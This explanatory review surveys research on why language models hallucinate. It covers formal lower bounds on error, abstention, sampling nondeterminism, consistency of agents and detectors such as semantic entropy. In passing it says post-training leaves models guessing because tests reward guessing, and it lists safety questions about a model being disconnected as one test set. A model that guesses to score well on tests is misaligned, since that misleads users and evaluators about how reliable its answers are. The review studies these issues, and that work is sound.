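Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate but made its programming results slightly worse, and it did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases. Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented misuse of real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with faulty references from 28% to 6%, but the share of claims that the cited source failed to support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to papers in PDF format, which the models could not open from the links they found. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on whether a source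 supported a claim 88% of the time in a check of about 120 claims.

Within a family, the larger models did better. The average fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60% for Opus 4.5. On medical guidelines, though, all three GPT-5 models failed on more than 92% of claims. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first answer also appeared again later in the conversation.

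Fan and colleagues then gave models 350 short questions to test when they would abstain. Some were about real but obscure subjects, such as works by local artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about artworks and papers that did not exist. Models abstained more readily when the subject was invented and hallucinated more when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an invented title resembles nothing in the training data, while an obscure one appears there just enough to prompt a guess.

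If so, models are better at recognising complete ignorance than partial knowledge. A larger model has partial knowledge of more subjects, so as a model grows, it could at first guess more about a topic and only later learn the answer. Reasoning before answering also affects how often models abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often when it reasoned, especially on obscure subjects, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

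## Is there a level of error that scaling cannot remove?

Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, so a model whose training data never mentioned the date can only guess or abstain, however large the model is. Several research groups have built proofs on limits like this one. Some of the proofs set a minimum error rate for models that imitate their training text, and another shows that every model must fail somewhere.

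### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) assume ideal conditions in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps to determine them, and far more possible statements of the same kind are false than true. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model trains on many such posts and then writes new ones without a prompt, and Kalai and Vempala ask how many of the new posts will be false.

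That depends on how much the training data left out, which a method of Alan Turing's, published by I. J. Good in 1953, can estimate. It counts the facts that appear exactly once and divides by the number of training statements. Suppose there are ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Jon Fosse's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure person. Two of the ten statements contain a fact that appears once, so the estimate is 20%. To see why this works, remove any one statement and check whether the other nine contain the same fact. They lack it only if the removed statement was about one of the obscure people. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the data lacks. (Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but it becomes more precise as the data grows.)

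Kalai and Vempala also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, not how often it is right. Statements that the model writes with a probability of one in a million, for example, should on average each make up a millionth of real text. In the birthday example, facts missing from the training data make up about 20% of real text, so a calibrated model has to spread about 20% of its probability over statements that aren't in its training data. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so about 20% of what it writes will be false.

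The full result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

share of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods, and n is the number of training statements. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. Suppose M is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and the model trains on a million statements. The last two terms are then 0.03% and 0.7%, so at least about 19.3% of the model's statements will be false.

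This version of the bound also requires all unseen statements to be equally likely. If Alexa Wilkins ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn her habit and make fewer errors than the formula implies. The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule.

Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum, so no proof could raise it much. In the 20% case, the model repeats memorised facts 80% of the time and writes random unseen statements the other 20%.

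The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum. Adding parameters can bring a model down to this minimum but not below it. Most models are probably well above it for many kinds of fact, since small models also fail to recall facts they have seen many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. Each list described a film by its actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. An error might be naming Christopher Nolan instead of Denis Villeneuve as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. As the share of statements with a once-only fact rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less well calibrated, which helps explain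 why the share of false output stayed well below 100%.

Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This moved probability towards facts the models had learned well. It cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The experiments included transformers as well as the simple list models, but used small artificial collections of facts. They confirm the mechanism, but don't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

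### What happens to the minimum as data grows

More data changes which facts appear only once, because some obscure birthdays turn up a second time while new ones appear for the first time. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many large collections, the fraction of entities that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which leaves more facts with only one mention.

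But the bound uses M, the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of statements, and M can fall even if the fraction of distinct facts that appear once stays constant. Suppose a million statements contain 400,000 distinct facts, half of which appear once. M is then 200,000 divided by a million, or 20%. If the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the number of statements, roughly as vocabulary does in a growing text, a hundred million statements would contain 4 million distinct facts. If half of them still appear once, M is 2 million divided by 100 million, or 2%, so the minimum has fallen by nine-tenths.

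Other kinds of fact may behave differently. Almost every new post about someone's lunch describes a new lunch, so M could stay high however many posts a developer collects. Kalai and Vempala suggest that M might be about half for such posts. They expect most books and articles to appear in several places, such as library catalogues and their writers' websites, so they see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suspect that models do so because of limited capacity. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that some recent models rarely invent citations.

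### Why writing true statements is harder than checking them

In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the argument covers errors in general, and it allows for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know." It compares a model's writing with a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements in this task are true ones from the training source, and half are falsehoods picked at random. In the version without prompts, the result is

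error rate ≥ 2 × (checking error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

The proof turns the model into a checker that labels a statement valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. The checker can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in the model's writing.

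The checker may accept a falsehood. Falsehoods make up half of the checking task and there are E of them, so each makes up 1/(2E) of the task. The checker accepts a falsehood only if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share.

It may also reject a true statement because the model gives that statement too low a probability. If δ is zero, the low-probability statements as a group are as common in the model's output as in real text. At most V of them are true, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones make up at most V/E of the model's output. The rest of the group's probability must be on falsehoods. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

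A checker with no information about someone's birthday does no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time. If 20% of questions are about such birthdays, the checker is wrong 10% of the time overall. Doubling that gives 20%, which matches the earlier bound. The exact bound for questions with prompts includes some corrections for chance. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, a model must answer at least about 18% of questions incorrectly.

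Kalai and colleagues also explain why pre-training should make δ small. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling so that all the model's probabilities add up to 1, would reduce its loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so a flexible enough model should end up with little miscalibration of this kind.

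A better model can remove some of the errors covered by the inequality. For example, an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. If "she" and "he" are equally common at the start of the sentence, this model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. But no model design can remove errors about unseen birthdays, because it cannot supply the missing information.

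### How a model can avoid the minimum

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This does not contradict either bound, because both subtract miscalibration. Admissions of ignorance are rare in training text, and a calibrated model's output contains them equally rarely. A model that abstained on all the unseen birthdays would no longer match the text. In the 20% example, its miscalibration would be about 20%, and the minimum error rate would fall to zero.

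Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that does not hallucinate. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to do things like add 3 and 8 or give the chemical symbol for gold, and it answers anything else with "I don't know." They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. They argue that hallucination persists after post-training largely because tests reward guessing.

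The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can therefore mislead. To abstain more, a model must stop matching the statistics of ordinary text, but it can still accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that a capable model can often abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly.

A model that abstains still hasn't given the correct birthday. Accuracy on such questions will stay low unless the model can search for the answer, but the number of false answers can fall much further.

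### Correct answers chosen to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a result that sounds much stronger. It treats a model as any computable procedure that turns a question into an answer, whatever its size, design or training data. It assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and counts a model as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong.

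The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A table lists all the models along one side and all the questions along the other, with each model's answers filled in. The proof then defines the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer on the diagonal. In this small example, every answer is a number, and each correct answer is the diagonal number plus 1.

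| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the list. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so training on more data does not eliminate error. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the answers of every model up to that point in the list, each model makes infinitely many errors. Model 2, for example, is wrong on question 2 and every question after it.

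The proof's weakness is that its correct answers depend on the models. In ordinary arithmetic the correct answers are fixed, and a calculator with enough memory gets all of them right. The proof shows that the calculator would fail if the correct answers were different, for example if 3 plus 8 were 12. No single model can be right in every possible world, but this does not mean that every model must be wrong about ours. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That step is hard to accept for questions whose answers are fixed.

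Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, in which the difficulty comes from the amount of computation. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. There are about a million such strings of length 20, and each extra letter doubles the number. A larger model can handle longer strings, but if its computing time grows only as a fixed power of the length, it will eventually be unable to list them all. Even then, it could run a program or decline the task. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to models that get outside help, such as a database. They also accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, though one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world.

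They acknowledge that they have not explained errors on problems that a model has the computing power to solve. One such problem is naming the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A table with a single entry could answer it, so the theorem cannot explain why a model wrongly says "Murakami".

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to articles that cited such theorems as a reason to accept hallucinations. They accept the mathematics and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers for which every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. But they object that counting the questions a model gets wrong ignores how often people ask them.

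Suppose half of the questions a model receives are one character long, a quarter are two, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 30 characters fails on infinitely many possible questions, but they come up only about once in a billion times (2⁻³⁰). Engineers accept similar risks when they compress data, since a good code can fail on a vast number of possible messages if those messages hardly ever occur.

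Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are, enough correct training data can make the chance of an error as small as one likes, provided the data is drawn from the same source as users' questions. Their proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in its training data with the answer and returns a blank for anything else. As the data grows, the stored questions eventually include almost every question that people are likely to ask.

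This takes an impractical amount of data. For an alphabet of 27 characters, if nearly all questions have at most 20 characters, their formula calls for more than 10³⁰ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1%. They also show that no other method could do much better in the worst case without making assumptions about language. They don't propose the program for practical use. Real models need far less data because language has patterns they can exploit, but arbitrary facts like birthdays have the fewest.

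This result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's minimum. If the source of the data never changes, the share of unseen facts eventually falls towards zero as the data grows, and the minimum falls with it. In practice, the data may run out first, and the world keeps producing new facts.

The Rote Memorizer's hallucination rate also depends on what counts as an error. Suzuki and colleagues count its blanks as failures unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If they counted blanks as abstentions, the program would never hallucinate, even with a single training example, but it would be nearly useless.

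### Reliability on a limited range of tasks

Most users do not need a model that can answer every question. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish between being reliable on every task and being reliable on a fixed job, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction. If an unlimited range of tasks keeps producing new kinds of failure that need new fixes, no finite set of fixes can cover them all. On a fixed job, they argue, the same failures recur, so a modest set of fixes can cover most of them. In one set of programming tests, for example, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models.

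Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that long answers need not fail, because only about 5% to 10% of tokens involve a difficult choice. The popular argument that long answers must fail assumes that every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, a 500-token answer has only a 0.7% chance of being entirely right (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If only 25 of the tokens carry that risk and the rest carry almost none, the chance rises to about 78%.

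The optimistic half of their case rests more on assumptions than on proof. They assume that the number of known kinds of failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, so finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many observed failures. They call this a postulate and say nobody has yet tested it by tracking new kinds of failure within one fixed job. They also assume that each job has a limited number of kinds of failure.

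A short list of failure types can also cover many missing facts. "Wrong date" is one type, but correcting one date doesn't correct the others. A search tool could fix many of them at once if the dates are in the documents it searches. This is a reason to expect high reliability on narrow, well-documented jobs, but that reliability would come from limiting the task and adding tools, not from scaling.

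### Which account do the proofs favour?

The simplest argument for the capability account is that a model which predicts text better will be more truthful. Kalai and Vempala show that this is true only up to a point, and they expect even an ideal "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Supporters of the account can still argue that more capable models will be better at recognising what they don't know, and will abstain. Abstaining, however, requires post-training that rewards it, so larger models and better prediction are not enough on their own.

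These proofs give little support to the view that the failures begin before reasoning. None of them assumes that a model's representation of a question is wrong or unstable. They explain a large class of hallucinations by missing facts alone, and those would remain even if the model represented the question correctly and consistently.

Guessing can also explain some inconsistency. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. Random sampling from many plausible dates is enough to produce different answers, even if the model represents the question the same way each time.

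The best examples of failures that begin before reasoning mostly fall outside Kalai and colleagues' theory. They mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the reply, so this answer doesn't count as an error. The proofs don't show how often such misunderstandings occur or whether scaling reduces them.

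One example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" does involve a representation that makes a question harder. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

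## Do larger models answer the same question the same way?

Scaling reduces inconsistency, but it improves accuracy more. On multiple-choice questions, larger models vary less from one attempt to the next. On longer tasks the gains are small, and smaller models are sometimes more consistent. Some of the variation is unrelated to how a model understands a question, so it isn't evidence that these failures begin before reasoning.

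### Variation without any change of meaning

Random sampling alone can produce contradictory answers, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If a model asked about the 2023 literature prize assigns a probability of 70% to "Jon" and 30% to "Haruki", two answers will begin with different names 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if the model processes the question identically both times.

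Developers can switch to greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. The same question should then get the same answer, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic.

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' questions together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly alter a model's probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything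 it writes afterwards builds on that token.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

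The 80 versions came from the same parameters and the same prompt, so they are not evidence that the model's interpretation was unstable. The differing answers about Feynman's birthplace were compatible, since Queens is part of New York City. To show that a model's interpretation is unstable, researchers have to change the wording or the context and find more disagreement than they get from repeating the same prompt.

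### The same mistake or a different one each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to repeat their mistakes or make different ones. They borrowed a method from statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Each answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Bias² is the squared distance from the average list over many attempts to the correct answer's list. Variance is the average squared distance from each attempt's list to that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when none of the error is systematic.

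Here are three invented models that each answer the literature question ten times, choosing between Fosse, Murakami and Ernaux.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Murakami | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 Fosse, 2 Murakami, 2 Ernaux | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 9 Fosse, 1 Murakami | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. The variance equals the chance that two attempts picked at random (with replacement) disagree, which is 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56.

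The model in the last row is the most accurate but also has the highest incoherence. When a model gives only the right answer and one wrong one, its incoherence equals the share of its answers that are right. Incoherence can therefore rise as a model becomes more accurate. One objection in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* is that the measure has little to do with incoherent reasoning in the ordinary sense. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who coauthored the study, replied to a critic that the total error and the share of it due to variance are separate questions. He is right, but judging whether a model will contradict itself requires knowing the amount of variance rather than its share of the error.

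The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on those tests therefore reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to context, and only sensitivity to context could reflect a change in interpretation.

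To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their incoherence also fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Results were similar on GPQA and for the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3's incoherence did not rise with size on MMLU's hardest questions.

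In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues report that both bias and variance drop as models grow. On the hardest questions, variance drops more slowly, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining error. A plausible reason is that a small model gets a hard question wrong every time, while a larger one sometimes gets it right. On an easy question, the small model is already right some of the time, and the larger one almost always is. The remaining errors are then the persistent ones, including any caused by mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is correct.

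Two other results seem to link intelligence to incoherence, but neither is strong evidence about how consistently a model answers a repeated question. In one, the researchers trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. But these models always took the most probable token, and the variance came from starting them at different points, not from repeating the same input. In the other, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but these rankings reflect the impressions of only eleven people.

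The most consistent finding was that the longer models reasoned about a question, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. In Qwen3, this relationship was nearly the same at every model size, and length predicted incoherence better than size did. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy barely differed between the two, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent.

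*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what this comparison shows. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more of them. The pattern could therefore come from the questions and tell us little about the models. A model may also write more when it is already uncertain, in which case the uncertainty would cause the length rather than result from it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

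Averaging several answers had a larger effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging can make a model more consistent without correcting the mistakes it makes every time.

None of this identifies where the variation starts. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. The upstream account also doesn't predict a particular split between bias and variance. Misreading a question would produce bias if the model misreads it the same way each time, and variance if the misreading changes. A missing fact would also produce either one, depending on whether the model settles on one guess or several.

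### Agents that succeed once but not every time

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a flight booking. A different choice early on can change the steps that follow, so small variations have more chances to grow. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, an agent running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 42% of tasks. The paper attributes this inconsistency to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour. Of these causes, ambiguous instructions come closest to the view that failures begin before reasoning, though there the fault lies in the task.

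Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared gains in accuracy with gains in consistency. The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research and problem-solving tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

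outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1, even if each failure is different.

Over two years, accuracy rose steadily, while outcome consistency stayed low and improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their behavior varies more. But a weak model can also get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time.

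Two entries on Princeton's online dashboard, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how much this matters. The table gives their accuracy and consistency. The task counts are calculated from those figures, which fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks rather than the five attempts used in the paper.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
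| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The entire difference in consistency comes from one task. But GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at about six more tasks, which makes it much more dependable for an airline's customers. The score hardly moved because reliable failure counts the same as reliable success. On Hägele and colleagues' measure, calculated from success and failure alone, GPT-5.5 would look worse, with an incoherence of about 0.21 against 0.13, although it failed only about half as often. Consistency can therefore improve slowly while useful reliability improves a lot, at least on τ-bench. On GAIA, which has more tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found barely any improvement in their overall reliability score, which also covers calibration and robustness.

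They also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable, which is essentially the capability account. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from that point. Under the formula, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2 × accuracy − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so consistency is almost guaranteed. At 80% it is only 0.36, the level for a model that fails one attempt in five on every task.

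The same study tested rewording by having GPT-4o rewrite the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The score was the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on τ-bench, up from 0.87 for GPT-5.2. Several models still lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the task can lead to a completely different search. Models lost less accuracy from broken tools than from rewording.

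These results fit Zhou and colleagues' 2024 finding that larger and more heavily trained models were steadier across phrasings, with exceptions. But a ratio of averages doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. The ratio also can't show whether a particular hallucination persists after rewording.

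### How nearby text pulls on an answer

A prompt often contains other text besides the question, such as search results or earlier messages. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how wrong words in a prompt affect Cerebras-GPT models of different sizes. In a typical test, models had to complete "The capital of Germany is" after a short text containing a wrong word. The researchers recorded how much the text raised the wrong word's logit, the raw score from which a model calculates a token's probability. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The table gives averages over many facts, with one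 example of each kind of text.

| Text before the question | Wrong word | Rise at 111 million parameters | Rise at 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | mammals | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random: "Telescope." | Telescope | 0.82 | 1.97 |

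False and related statements influenced larger models less, while irrelevant and random words influenced them more. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the influence of a false statement and raises that of a random word by about 65%. The same pattern appeared in the Pythia family.

Larger models are pulled more strongly towards irrelevant tokens in the prompt, and Kukreja and colleagues conclude that they become worse at ignoring them. But larger models also favour the right answer more strongly. With a random word in front of the question, the right answer's log-odds lead over that word grew from 5.54 to 8.24, or from about 250 to 1 to about 3,800 to 1, because the larger model's knowledge of the answer had grown by more than the pull had. After a false statement, the smallest model strongly favoured the false answer, while the largest favoured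 the right one by about 3 to 1.

The stronger pull could still matter for obscure facts. A rise of 1.97 multiplies a word's odds by about 7, which could be enough to change the answer if the candidates are almost equally likely. The study did not test this separately, and it used small models from 2023 without post-training, so the trends may not extend to current chatbots.

The strict upstream account predicts that answers will keep changing with context as models grow. False statements and related statements in the context influence larger models less, which is evidence against the account. Random words influence larger models more, which seems to fit the account better, but Kukreja and colleagues interpret this as copying regardless of meaning. They did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm this.

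A model whose answers don't change with the text in its prompt can also be consistently wrong. If a country moved its capital after the model's training ended, such a model would keep giving the old capital even when a document in the prompt correctly names the new one.

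## Are hallucinations passing guesses or settled errors?

If a model gets a question wrong because it misreads the wording, its answer should change when the question is reworded, whereas a falsehood it has learned should persist. We can therefore test the upstream account by rewording the questions a model gets wrong and counting how many answers change. Researchers have found many errors that change and many that don't. Interpreting a change is harder, because a model that doesn't know the answer may also guess differently each time.

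### Measuring the spread of answers

The best-known measure of how much a model's answers vary is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question ten times with random sampling and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simpler of their two versions, p is the share of the ten answers that fall into a group, and

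semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p, summed over all groups

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, naming Fosse five times, Murakami three times and Ernaux twice. The entropy over the names is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or about 2.30, even if all ten answers named Fosse.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Fosse | 0 |
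| 9 Fosse, 1 Murakami | 0.33 |
| 5 Fosse, 3 Murakami, 2 Ernaux | 1.03 |
| 10 Murakami | 0 |

The first and last rows show why the measure misses settled errors. It detects only disagreement among a model's answers, and a model that always outputs "Murakami" produces none.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it rated the wrong one as more doubtful 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores meaning and 50% for chance. They designed it for errors like one about the cancer drug sotorasib, where a model sometimes named the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They say it does not help with mistakes a model has learned from its training data.

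*Too Consistent to Detect* measured this gap in four models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that a model repeated in all sixteen of its answers. A gap was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected the repeated errors for having no variation. It still matters in practice because the varying errors became rarer as models grew, while the repeated ones did not.

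Most of the repeated errors don't seem to be popular myths. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Models trained on similar text would probably share a myth more often than that, although the overlap may also be low because the larger Llama model knew more of the answers.

### Level accuracy, changing answers

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses the term prompt multiplicity for cases where equivalent prompts give about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. It tests 16 older open-weight models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper's main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions that a model answers differently under at least two of the prompts. The table shows results for two of the models on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of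 medical exam questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (± standard deviation across prompts) | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

On Med-HALT the two models were equally accurate, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other model. Across the models, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one might expect from a test of popular misconceptions. Many more errors varied on Med-HALT.

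These figures are weaker evidence about wording than they seem. For Med-HALT, the researchers shuffled the answer options 20 times, and for TruthfulQA they shuffled six example questions placed before the real one. The question stayed the same, so a changed answer could reflect, for example, a tendency to pick the first option. Only Wiki-FACTOR used paraphrases in the main experiment. Ambiguity there ranged from 37% to 48%, but software wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked that they kept the original meaning.

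Ambiguity is also a sensitive measure, since one different answer in twenty is enough for a question to count as ambiguous. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer at least once on practically every question, so even Llama 2 was not guessing at random on every question.

Ganesh and colleagues also examined four methods of detecting hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, all four gave significantly different scores to stable and unstable answers, but none did so for right and wrong answers. They conclude that detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. This conclusion is a little too strong, because six of the eight comparisons between right and wrong answers on the other two benchmarks were significant.

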